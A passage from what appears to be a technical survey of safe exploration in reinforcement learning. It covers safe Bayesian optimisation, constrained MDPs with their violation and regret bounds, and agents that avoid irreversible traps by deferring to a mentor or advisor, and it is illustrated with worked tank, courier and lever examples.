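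1. In the worst case, the first tank rises to $2x_1+x_2$. This stays within 3 metres only if both levels start at 1, so (1, 1) is the only safe query.
2. The agent tries it and observes (1, 2). The coefficients in the first row therefore add up to 1, which is possible only if $a_{11}=1$ and $a_{12}=0$. Those in the second row add up to 2, so they are $a_{21}=s$ and $a_{22}=2-s$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1.
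3. The agent can now safely try (2, 1). The first tank will stay at 2 metres, and the second will rise to $2+s$, which is at most 3. Before the first query, either tank might have risen above 3 metres from this start.
4. It observes (2, 3), so $s=1$ and it knows the whole matrix.

An agent that had to choose both queries in advance could not have learned this system safely. If the upper limit were 2.9 metres instead of 3, even the first query would be unsafe and learning would be impossible.

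In general, the agent has to check every side of the safe region against the worst matrix that still fits its observations. This puts one optimisation problem inside another. Ahmadi and colleagues use duality, a standard way of turning a maximisation into an equivalent minimisation, to merge the two into a single linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

After each query, the algorithm looks for a safe start that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, meaning that it isn't a weighted sum of them. There are two possible endings:

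- If the agent finds $n$ independent starts, their outcomes determine $A$ completely. It therefore needs at most $n$ queries.
- If every safe start is a weighted sum of earlier ones, the agent can already predict all their outcomes. Further safe queries would tell it nothing and could never enlarge the safe set. Unless only one matrix still fits the observations, safe learning is impossible.

If $A$ lies strictly inside the known limits, any method, safe or not, needs at least $n$ queries. The safety requirement therefore adds no queries when safe learning is possible. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random systems with four numbers each, and it recovered every matrix in four queries.

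The guarantee covers only one step. From (2, 3), the second tank would rise to 5 metres on the next step, so someone has to reset the levels first. For systems that run for two steps, about $n/2$ runs are almost always enough if the set of safe starts has some volume. For systems that run forever, one run is usually enough, under stronger conditions. Deciding whether a start is safe forever is NP-hard even if the matrix is known, so Ahmadi and colleagues calculate a smaller set of starts that are certain to be safe.

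### How far the methods scale

A linear model avoids the exponential growth in the number of grid cells. For a system described by twelve numbers, with a range given for each number and each matrix entry, the linear program has about 10,000 unknowns, while the drone's grid in the previous section had 4 × 10¹⁵ cells. But a real drone isn't linear. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the method to a linear system plus a nonlinear part of limited size, and the agent then has to allow for the largest possible nonlinear effect.

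SafeOpt examines every setting on its list, so its standard form is limited to problems with few dimensions. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, most similar methods also need a grid and cannot directly handle a continuous range. The method in that paper chooses the most informative safe setting directly from the Gaussian process, which removes the need for a separate smoothness constant. More data still means more computation. A standard Gaussian process update solves a set of equations with one unknown per measurement, so doubling the number of measurements multiplies the work by about eight.

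Work from 2025 has focused on a more basic obstacle, the need to know $B$. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that SafeOpt and its extensions rely on an upper limit on the RKHS norm of an unknown function. The norm of a curve fitted to the data tends to be too low, because the true function may vary more between the measured points. The paper's algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm and comes with a proof of safety. It still needs some prior assumptions, because safe measurements cannot rule out a sudden drop somewhere else.

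### When the prior knowledge is wrong

These methods replace the harm that an agent would otherwise learn from with knowledge that the designer has to supply:

| Method | What it needs | What it promises | What can happen if that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-damage rule and barrier learner | Reliable damage signal, finitely many actions or pairs | Finitely many damage events, then none, with probability one | The agent loses safe actions or keeps unsafe ones |
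| SafeOpt | Safe start, limits on slope, roughness and noise | No unsafe trials, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Repeated unsafe trials |
| SafeMDP | The same, plus known outcomes for every action | No unsafe states and a way back, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Unsafe moves or no way back |
| Return-based exploration | Correct probabilities for the possible environments | A chosen chance of return for each plan | The agent gets stuck more often than intended |
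| Safe linear learning | Limits that contain the true matrix, accurate measurements | No unsafe queries, or proof that safe learning is impossible | A query leaves the safe region |

By the end, the barrier learner has found every unsafe pair, whereas SafeOpt avoids all settings it cannot certify as safe and never learns which of them are actually unsafe. SafeOpt's guarantee may also fail in up to 5 per cent of runs if δ is 0.05, and it does not limit the number of unsafe trials in those runs.

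A wrong smoothness constant can make SafeOpt unsafe immediately. In the stimulation example, comfort falls by 1 point per unit of strength. If the designer believes it falls by at most 0.5, an exact measurement of 4 at strength 0 certifies strengths up to 8, twice the safe maximum. Distant settings tend to be the most uncertain, so the agent might try 8 next and measure a comfort of −4. Strength 8 would still stay on the list of certified settings, because the measurement at strength 0 put it there and SafeOpt's rule never removes a certified setting.

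The tank example can also fail in a way that is harder to detect. Suppose $a_{21}$ is really 1.5, outside its assumed range, and the other coefficients are unchanged. The query (1, 1) gives (1, 2.5), which is safe and consistent with the agent's assumptions. The agent then calculates that starting from (1.5, 1) will bring the second tank to between 2.75 and 3 metres. The water actually reaches 3.25 metres, and the agent discovers the error only because the tank has overflowed.

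Designers often don't know the constants that the proofs require. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies rule-of-thumb confidence intervals as a possible source of safety violations in SafeOpt and similar methods. (Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting using a statistical model such as a Gaussian process.) The paper proposes LoSBO, which instead bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the measurement noise. If the agent measures 4.2 at strength 0 and the noise is at most 0.5, the true comfort is at least 3.7. If comfort changes by at most 2 points per unit of strength, strengths up to 1.85 are safe, whatever the Gaussian process predicts.

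LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers can often obtain a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, but have no similar practical way to obtain the RKHS norm. LoSBO performed well in numerical experiments, but the 2024 paper does not guarantee how much of the safe set it explores and leaves that question for later work. LoSBO also fails if the Lipschitz constant is too small, as in the stimulation example.

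A designer who doubts the constant could combine the two approaches. The agent would expand its safe set as SafeOpt does, but permanently drop any setting that causes damage. Provided safe settings never cause damage, each setting would cause damage at most once if the constant is wrong, and never if it is correct.

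## How fast do violations stop when only the average harm is limited?

Many designers cannot rule out harm altogether but can say how much they will accept on average. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps and follows one policy throughout each episode. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $b$:

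$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}R_h\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h\right]\le b.$$

Suppose a courier's van carries 100 parcels a day, and the firm accepts an average of one broken parcel a day. On a cliff road, the van overturns one day in a hundred and breaks all 100 parcels. On a bumpy road, exactly one parcel breaks every day. Both roads meet the limit, and the CMDP treats them as equally safe. The firm can count a crash as more than 100 broken parcels, but any finite number still allows some rate of crashes. If a crash counts as 10,000 broken parcels, the limit permits one crash every 10,000 days on average.

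The usual measure of safety during learning is the cumulative violation. If the agent follows policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ in its first $N$ episodes, this is

$$V_N=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[C^{\pi_k}-b\bigr]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It depends on the policies, not on what happens when the agent follows them. A firm that uses the cliff road every day has a cumulative violation of zero for ever, although it wrecks a van every hundred days or so.

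How hard it is to stay within the limit depends largely on the Slater gap,

$$\zeta=b-\min_\pi C^\pi,$$

which is how far below the limit the safest policy can go. If the safest road breaks 0.4 parcels a day on average, the gap is 0.6.

### Why optimism leads to violations

A simpler firm might deliver one parcel a day and accept a breakage rate of 10 per cent. Parcels never break on the main road, while one in five breaks on the shortcut, but the firm earns 1 extra by taking the shortcut. The best policy is to take the shortcut with probability one half, which makes the breakage rate exactly 10 per cent. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a CMDP may not.

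Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study agents that don't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. Their first method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate all these quantities from the data so far.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. After $n$ observations, the margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.
3. Find the most favourable CMDP that fits within the margins, and compute its best policy with a linear program.
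4. Follow that policy for one episode.

Optimism leads the agent to try things it knows little about, but here it applies to costs as well as rewards. If the firm estimates the shortcut's breakage rate at 20 per cent, give or take 5 points, it plans as if the rate were 15 per cent. It then takes the shortcut with probability 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, so the firm's true breakage rate is 13.3 per cent.

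The excess is roughly proportional to the margin of error, which after $k$ days is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$. Since $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt N$ is about $2\sqrt N$, the total excess over $N$ days grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, while the average per day goes to zero. Efroni and colleagues prove upper bounds of order $\sqrt N$ for both cumulative violation and regret. According to *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), these were the first such results for learning in an unknown CMDP.

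An agent that deletes unsafe actions doesn't have this problem, because a deleted action can do no more harm. The firm here has no action to delete and must instead find the right mixture of two roads. Each correction may leave it slightly above the limit.

### Putting a price on harm

The linear program has at least one unknown for every combination of state, action and step, so it becomes slow in large environments. Primal-dual methods replace the limit with a price $y$ for each unit of cost. In each episode, the agent does the following:

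1. It finds the policy with the highest estimated reward minus $y$ times the estimated cost. This is an ordinary MDP without a constraint, so standard methods can solve it.
2. It follows that policy and updates its estimates.
3. It raises the price if the policy's estimated cost $\hat C^\pi$ was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

$$y\leftarrow\max\{0,\ y+\beta(\hat C^\pi-b)\}.$$

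Here β is a step size. The policy is the "primal" variable and the price is the "dual" one.

At price $y$, the shortcut is worth $1-0.2y$ to the courier firm, so the firm always takes it when the price is below 5 and never takes it when the price is above 5. Suppose the firm already knows the true costs, and β is 1. The price rises by 0.1 a day for 50 days and then hovers around 5, while the firm alternates between the two roads. Over the next 1,000 days, the firm's policy exceeds the limit by 0.1 on 500 days and stays 0.1 below it on the other 500. The excesses and shortfalls sum to zero, but the cumulative violation counts only the excesses, so it rises by 50.

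For their linear programming methods, Efroni and colleagues bounded the sum of the amounts by which episodes exceeded the limit. For their Lagrange multiplier methods, they could only bound a weaker sum, in which episodes under the limit offset those over it. They left open whether a Lagrange multiplier method could achieve the stronger guarantee.

Whether cancellation matters depends on the kind of harm. The alternating firm and a firm that tosses a coin each morning both break one parcel in ten on average, so they are equally good if only the total number of broken parcels matters. But *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a limit can cause irreversible harm. Extra caution with later patients does not offset that harm.

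Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, stop the alternation with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. If the firm takes the shortcut with probability $x$, it now maximises

$$x-\frac{1}{2\beta}\bigl[\,y+\beta(0.2x-0.1)\,\bigr]_+^2.$$

With β = 20 and an initial price of zero, the firm takes the shortcut with probability 1 on the first two days, 0.75 on the third and 0.5 from then on. The squared term makes it best to mix the two roads, whereas under a fixed price one road is always better than the other.

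When the costs are unknown, the method's cumulative violation and regret both grow like $\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, even when better episodes can't offset worse ones. Ignoring constants, this means at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes, and at most 10,000 of the first million, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. The agent also needs to know a policy that is strictly within the limit, which it follows at the start to improve its estimates. Müller and colleagues give the example of a racing car that stays on the track but drives very slowly.

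*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) obtains the same growth rates with a simpler change to how the penalty on harm is updated. The update adds up only the estimated harm above the limit, so episodes below the limit no longer offset those above it. The method also covers large state spaces that a limited number of features can describe. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) obtains square-root growth for an agent that runs continuously instead of in episodes.

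### Pessimism about cost

An agent can avoid violations by being optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost. If the firm's estimate for the shortcut is again 20 per cent, give or take 5 points, it plans for 25 per cent and takes the shortcut with probability 0.4. It then breaks 8 per cent and gives up 0.1 a day in earnings. The estimation error now increases the regret instead of the violation.

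This works only if the agent has a safe alternative. Before its first trip, the firm has to allow for the shortcut breaking every parcel, so it can use the shortcut on at most one day in ten. If the firm didn't know that the main road was safe, it couldn't be sure that any policy met the limit.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore give the agent a policy that is strictly within the limit, along with that policy's expected cost. The agent follows this policy until even a pessimistic estimate puts its cost less than halfway from its true value to the limit. From then on, the agent can choose any policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most $b$, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it follows meets the limit. If the known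 policy is a margin $\zeta_0$ below the limit, regret grows like

$$\frac{H^3}{\zeta_0}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|N},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $N$ except through logarithms.

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows no safe policy but knows that some policy achieves a particular expected cost below $b$. The agent uses a penalty-based method with a stricter limit, $b-\varepsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. Over $N$ episodes, these reductions add up to a multiple of $\sqrt N$, enough to offset the accumulated estimation errors. The total violation therefore stays below a constant, but this total lets caution in later episodes cancel earlier violations.

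The constant can also be very large. Its main term is about $(H-b)\,H^4|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|/\zeta^2$, ignoring a numerical factor and a logarithm. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a gap of $\zeta=1$, this equals $H-b$ times 40 million. No policy can exceed the limit by more than $H-b$ per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 40 million episodes.

If safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones, keeping the total violation nearly constant requires the reduction in the harm limit to cover the error in almost every episode, not just in total. Zuo and colleagues achieve this by shrinking the reduction more slowly. They also add terms that stop the policy and the Lagrange multiplier from oscillating, so the agent's latest policy approaches the best one. The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy, but the algorithm takes the Slater gap as an input. Cumulative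 violation grows at most logarithmically, but the bound on regret grows like $N^{5/6}$. After a million episodes, $N^{5/6}$ is 100,000, whereas $\sqrt N$ is 1,000.

Zuo and colleagues extend their method to limits that the agent must estimate from noisy observations, as *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* does. A pessimistic agent then plans for a limit stricter than its estimate.

### What a small Slater gap costs

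Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, count how many samples an agent needs to find a good policy with query access. They compare two requirements for the final policy, whose reward must be within η of the best. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's cost can exceed the limit by up to η. The number of samples is then about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$, the same as without a constraint. Under strict feasibility, the policy must meet the limit exactly, and the number rises to

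$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\eta^2}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

To be sure of meeting the limit, the agent aims for a cost below it by a small margin $x$. It can achieve this by mixing the best policy with the safest one, giving the safest a share of $x/\zeta$. Total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the mixing loses at most $x/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep this loss within $\eta$, the agent can set $x$ no higher than $\eta\zeta(1-\gamma)$. It therefore has to estimate costs to within that margin, and the number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin.

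In the earlier example with 1,000 state-action pairs, a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.1, relaxed feasibility still takes about 10¹¹ samples. Strict feasibility takes about 10¹³ if the gap is 10 and 10¹⁵ if it is 1. At the largest possible gap, which is 100, strict feasibility needs no more samples than relaxed feasibility.

Similar results hold without a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds that an agent learning in episodes needs about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^3/\eta^2$ samples for relaxed feasibility and $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^5/(\eta^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), the number of samples needed for strict feasibility also grows like $1/(\eta^2\zeta^2)$. All these figures are for finding a safe final policy, and the agent may break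 the limit many times before it finds one.

### Starting with a barely safe policy

An agent that must meet the limit in every episode also has difficulty if the policy it knows at the start is much closer to the limit than the safest one. Suppose the courier firm knows only an old road that breaks 9 per cent of parcels, which is a margin $\zeta_0$ of 0.01 below the limit. Another road never breaks a parcel, so the Slater gap is 0.1, but the firm doesn't know this. If an untested road might break every parcel, the firm can try it on only 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent, of days. If the firm knew about the safe road and used it on the other days, it could try the untested road on 10 per cent of days.

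In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), the agent looks for a safer policy before it looks for a more rewarding one. In each round, it picks the policy whose optimistic cost estimate is furthest below the limit. It then mixes that policy with the known safe one so that the mixture meets the limit even under a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. The search ends when the agent is confident that it has a policy with a margin of at least half the Slater gap. This policy replaces the known safe one for the rest of the learning.

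With high probability, every policy the agent follows meets the limit. As a function of $N$ and the two margins, regret grows like

$$\frac{\sqrt N}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{\zeta_0\,\zeta},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For the courier's margins and a million episodes, this is 10,000 + 1,000, whereas a method that always relied on the old road would have a bound of $\sqrt N/\zeta_0$, or 100,000. The result holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the distribution of costs stays the same.

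Zuo and Stradi also prove that no method that always meets the limit can have a lower rate in general. The second term comes from a situation where one of two untested roads is below the limit by a margin ζ and the other is above it by a larger margin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Telling them apart takes about $1/\zeta^2$ trips, and the agent can safely use them on only about a fraction $\zeta_0/\zeta$ of days, so it needs about $1/(\zeta_0\zeta)$ days, or about 1,000 for the courier firm.

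"Zero violation" here means that the expected number of breakages, calculated before the agent tosses its coin, is within the limit. On a day when the coin selects the untested road, the expected number may be far above it. A firm that took the same road every hundredth day, without tossing a coin, would cause the same average harm but have a positive cumulative violation.

### Limits at every step

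A limit on an episode's total cost also allows a dangerous step if the other steps are safe enough. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) give each state its own cost and add up only the excess over the limit at each step, so safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones. A permitted policy must have no chance of reaching a state whose cost is above the limit.

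Their agent records every transition it sees and assumes that all others are impossible. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states it believes are unsafe to find the states from which it might be unable to avoid them. The barrier learner that stores transitions does the same kind of calculation. The agent then chooses the most promising actions that avoid all of these states, where such actions exist.

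One of the two causes of violations is that the agent observes costs with noise, so it may not realise that a state is unsafe. A state whose cost is Δ above the limit takes about $1/\Delta^2$ visits to recognise, and each visit adds a violation of Δ, so the state contributes about $1/\Delta$ in total. If every unsafe state is at least Δ above the limit, the total over all states is at most about $|\mathcal S|/\Delta$, however long the agent runs. Without such a gap, the bound grows like $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|NH}$. Xiong and colleagues show that every method with reasonably low regret has violations of this order in some environment.

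Second, a transition that the agent hasn't seen before may take it somewhere dangerous. Each combination of state, action, step and next state can surprise it only once, so with ten states, four actions and ten steps there are at most 4,000 surprises. Rare transitions take longer to appear, but this doesn't increase the maximum number of surprises. In experiments, the agent's reward approached the best achievable without the agent entering an unsafe state, while methods for ordinary CMDPs converged to policies with low expected violation.

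The method in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) satisfies the limit at every step, even though some states are unsafe. But according to Xiong and colleagues, it assumes the agent already knows part of the graph of states and actions.

### A comparison of the guarantees

The table shows how violations and regret grow with the number of episodes $N$. It leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the environment. The guarantees in all but the last row hold with high probability.

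| Constraint | Known at the start | Violations | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, with cancellation | The Slater gap is positive | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ | Efroni and colleagues, price-based methods |
| Average cost, each excess counted | Some policy meets the limit | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ | Efroni and colleagues, linear programs |
| Average cost, with cancellation | An achievable cost below the limit | Bounded | $\sqrt N/\zeta$ | Liu and colleagues |
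| Average cost, each excess counted | The Slater gap | Nearly constant | $N^{5/6}$ | Zuo and colleagues |
| Average cost, met in every episode | A policy with margin $\zeta_0$ | None | $\sqrt N/\zeta+1/(\zeta_0\zeta)$ | Zuo and Stradi |
| Limit at every step | Some policy is always safe | $\sqrt N$, or bounded if unsafe states are clearly above the limit | $\sqrt N$ | Xiong and colleagues |
| No damage, almost surely | Reliable damage signal, query access | At most one damage event per unsafe pair | No bound | Castellano and colleagues, barrier learner |

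Violations in the last row are actual damage events, but in the rows on average cost they are the amounts by which expected cost exceeds the limit. An agent with no violations in the fifth row can therefore keep causing damage forever, as long as its average cost stays within the limit.

### Is an almost-sure limit easier to learn than an average one?

At zero tolerance, the two kinds of limit rule out the same policies. But expected damage can't be below zero, so no policy can be strictly within the limit, and the Slater gap is at most zero. Every bound that divides by the gap then becomes infinite. The methods that keep average violations bounded or at zero therefore have no guarantee, whereas the barrier learner still finishes in finite expected time.

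The barrier learner can rule out a state-action pair after one damage event, but a single event can't prove that a route's average harm is too high. Telling a breakage rate of 11 per cent from one of 10 per cent takes thousands of trips, and even then the agent may only need to use the route slightly less often.

When harm is rare and minor, a limit on average harm is easier to learn to meet than a ban on all harm. Suppose every road has a one-in-a-million chance that a falling stone breaks the parcel. This barely affects a firm that accepts a 10 per cent breakage rate, so the firm never needs to find out about the stones. A firm with zero tolerance would have no safe road, and the first-damage rule would eventually delete every road.

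This advantage disappears if rare harm is severe. If a falling stone does 10 million units of damage, the risk of one adds 10 units to the expected damage of every trip. A firm that must keep its average damage within 1 unit then has to know about the stones too, and it would need about a million trips, on average, to see the first one fall.

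## What if one mistake cannot be undone?

A limit on unsafe trials is of little use if the first one can end the process. In the earlier example with ten courier routes, three of them unsafe, the zero-tolerance search spends an average of 30 days on unsafe routes and breaks three parcels. If the danger were a cliff instead and the firm had only one van, the first accident would end the search, after 33 days on average.

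The bound on exposure still technically holds, because only about ten of those 33 days were on unsafe routes and a firm without a van takes no further risks. But the firm never identifies the other two unsafe routes, so its detection time is infinite. Under the first-damage rule, the firm identifies an unsafe route only when it has an accident there, so it cannot finish the search with the van intact. Even a firm that settles for the first harmless route would lose its van in three runs out of ten.

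### Where the proofs assume survival

For a single unsafe action at zero tolerance, the average wait of $1/\mu_a$ tries does not assume that the agent survives damage, because the wait ends when the damage occurs. The proof relies on that assumption when it adds the waits for several actions together, since the second wait begins after the first accident and the agent must still be able to try the remaining actions. If the designer tolerates some damage, the agent must survive damage even when testing a single action. With the settings used earlier, the test cannot drop a route before the fourth breakage.

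The theorem on delayed harm relies on the same assumption, because query access lets the agent try any state-action pair straight after a crash. In the sledge example, the agent has to crash at the bend twice, once for each steering action, before it can trace the danger back to the summit.

The results remain useful if the knowledge gained from an accident survives it. A manufacturer that tests one robot at a time and passes the barrier table on to the next would lose at most one robot for each pair that can cause damage directly. A spacecraft or a surgical patient cannot be replaced, so the agent has to get this knowledge without causing accidents itself. Designers can build it in beforehand, as in the methods that expand a safe set, or an overseer can supply it during learning.

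### Delegating to an advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding traps, for the same reason that it cannot be sure which of two levers is harmless.

According to Kosoy, most regret bounds avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the agent after each one or judge it only by what was still possible from the state it was in. An agent in a trap meets that last standard perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to meet this standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

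Kosoy's agent has one extra action, delegation, which lets an advisor act in its place. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what happened. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run reward still achievable, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

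The agent works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and removes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

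Suppose a machine has three levers. One wrecks the machine for good, and the other two earn 1 and 2 a day. A technician pulls the two harmless levers at random. The agent starts with six hypotheses, one for each arrangement, and has to call the technician on the first day. If the technician's lever earns 2, the agent pulls that lever from then on. If it earns 1, the agent keeps calling until the technician pulls the other harmless lever. The agent makes two calls on average and then earns 2 a day, which is more than the technician's average of 1.5.

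The number of calls is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor helps to tell them apart. Kosoy proves that a call yields on average at least

$$\eta\,\log\bigl(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon-1}\bigr)$$

units of information, and the agent lacks only $\log N$ units at the start. With ten equally likely hypotheses, ε = 0.25 and η = 0.01, it makes at most about 2,300 calls on average over its whole life, leaving aside runs in which it removes the true hypothesis.

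The agent removes the true hypothesis with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9 per cent here, and might then enter a trap. Making η ten times smaller reduces this bound to 0.9 per cent but raises the limit on calls to about 23,000. Kosoy chooses η to balance the risk against the number of calls, which then grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. If this horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the number of calls rises only tenfold, so the rate of delegation falls to zero as the horizon grows.

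The agent's regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, is at most a constant times

$$\left(N^6\,\log N\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\bar t$ measures how costly a mistake can be if it isn't fatal. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.25 and $\bar t$ = 0, this falls below 10 per cent only for horizons of about 140 billion steps, even if the unspecified constant is 1.

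### Pessimism about anything new

Except for simple machines, it is hard to write a finite list of world-models that is certain to contain the true one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

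Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Suppose nobody has ever opened a particular valve. The agent's list of models contains the true model of the world and a second model that makes the same predictions until the valve opens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made while the valve is closed can't favour either model, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If β is high enough, the second model is always among those the agent considers. The worst-case value of opening the valve is therefore zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor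 decide.

Nobody has to tell the agent about the valve. The same argument covers any event $E$ that is simple enough to compute. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the ratio of the gloomy model's probability to that of the true one. If $w$ is one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, 99 per cent safety requires the agent to leave out no more than one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first. If that raised $w$ to one half, leaving out one part in 200,000 would be enough.

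This safety guarantee holds from the agent's first step onward, but the performance results hold only in the limit. The agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either, so the total number of requests could still be infinite. They know of no finite-time performance bounds for environments this general, where they note that traps make regret bounds impossible.

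Caution about everything new can also keep the agent from good outcomes, such as a cure for a disease, because the theorem applies to any unprecedented event. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, the agent takes the better one more than half the time in the long run. The method is also far too slow to run except with very simple sets of models.

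### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that does not calculate with world-models. The agent sees only the current state and, if it asks, the action a mentor would take there, and it never learns how dangerous anything is. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's.

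The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answer in one state to other states. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from state $s'$ in another state $s$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own action in $s$, by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. They call this assumption local generalisation.

A perfectly safe mentor isn't enough by itself. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. With $L = 1$, a wrong action is fatal about once in 40,000 tries on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving is roughly one in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues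 prove that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can do this badly in the worst case.

The mentor's policy therefore has to follow some pattern. They assume that it belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were fatal. (Formally, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the states are not too concentrated. Both measure how many different patterns of behaviour the class contains.)

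*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), gives the more general version of the algorithm. The agent asks for help at random to train an ordinary learner, which predicts what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is more than a distance $r$ away, the agent also asks for help. A wrong prediction that passes this check therefore adds at most $Lr$ to the risk.

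If $n$ numbers describe the state, Plaut and colleagues set $r=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and make about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ random requests. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class, the learner then makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong predictions, so the total added risk is at most

$$T^{1/(2n+2)}\times L\,T^{-1/(n+1)}=L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

For $n$ = 1 and a million steps, that means about 32 wrong predictions, each adding at most $0.001L$. Unlike the barrier learner, which stops making mistakes after a finite time, this agent makes more mistakes the longer it runs. But it sets $r$ according to the length of the run, so in longer runs each mistake is less dangerous and the total risk is smaller.

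The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is very slow if many numbers describe the state:

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a request, in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
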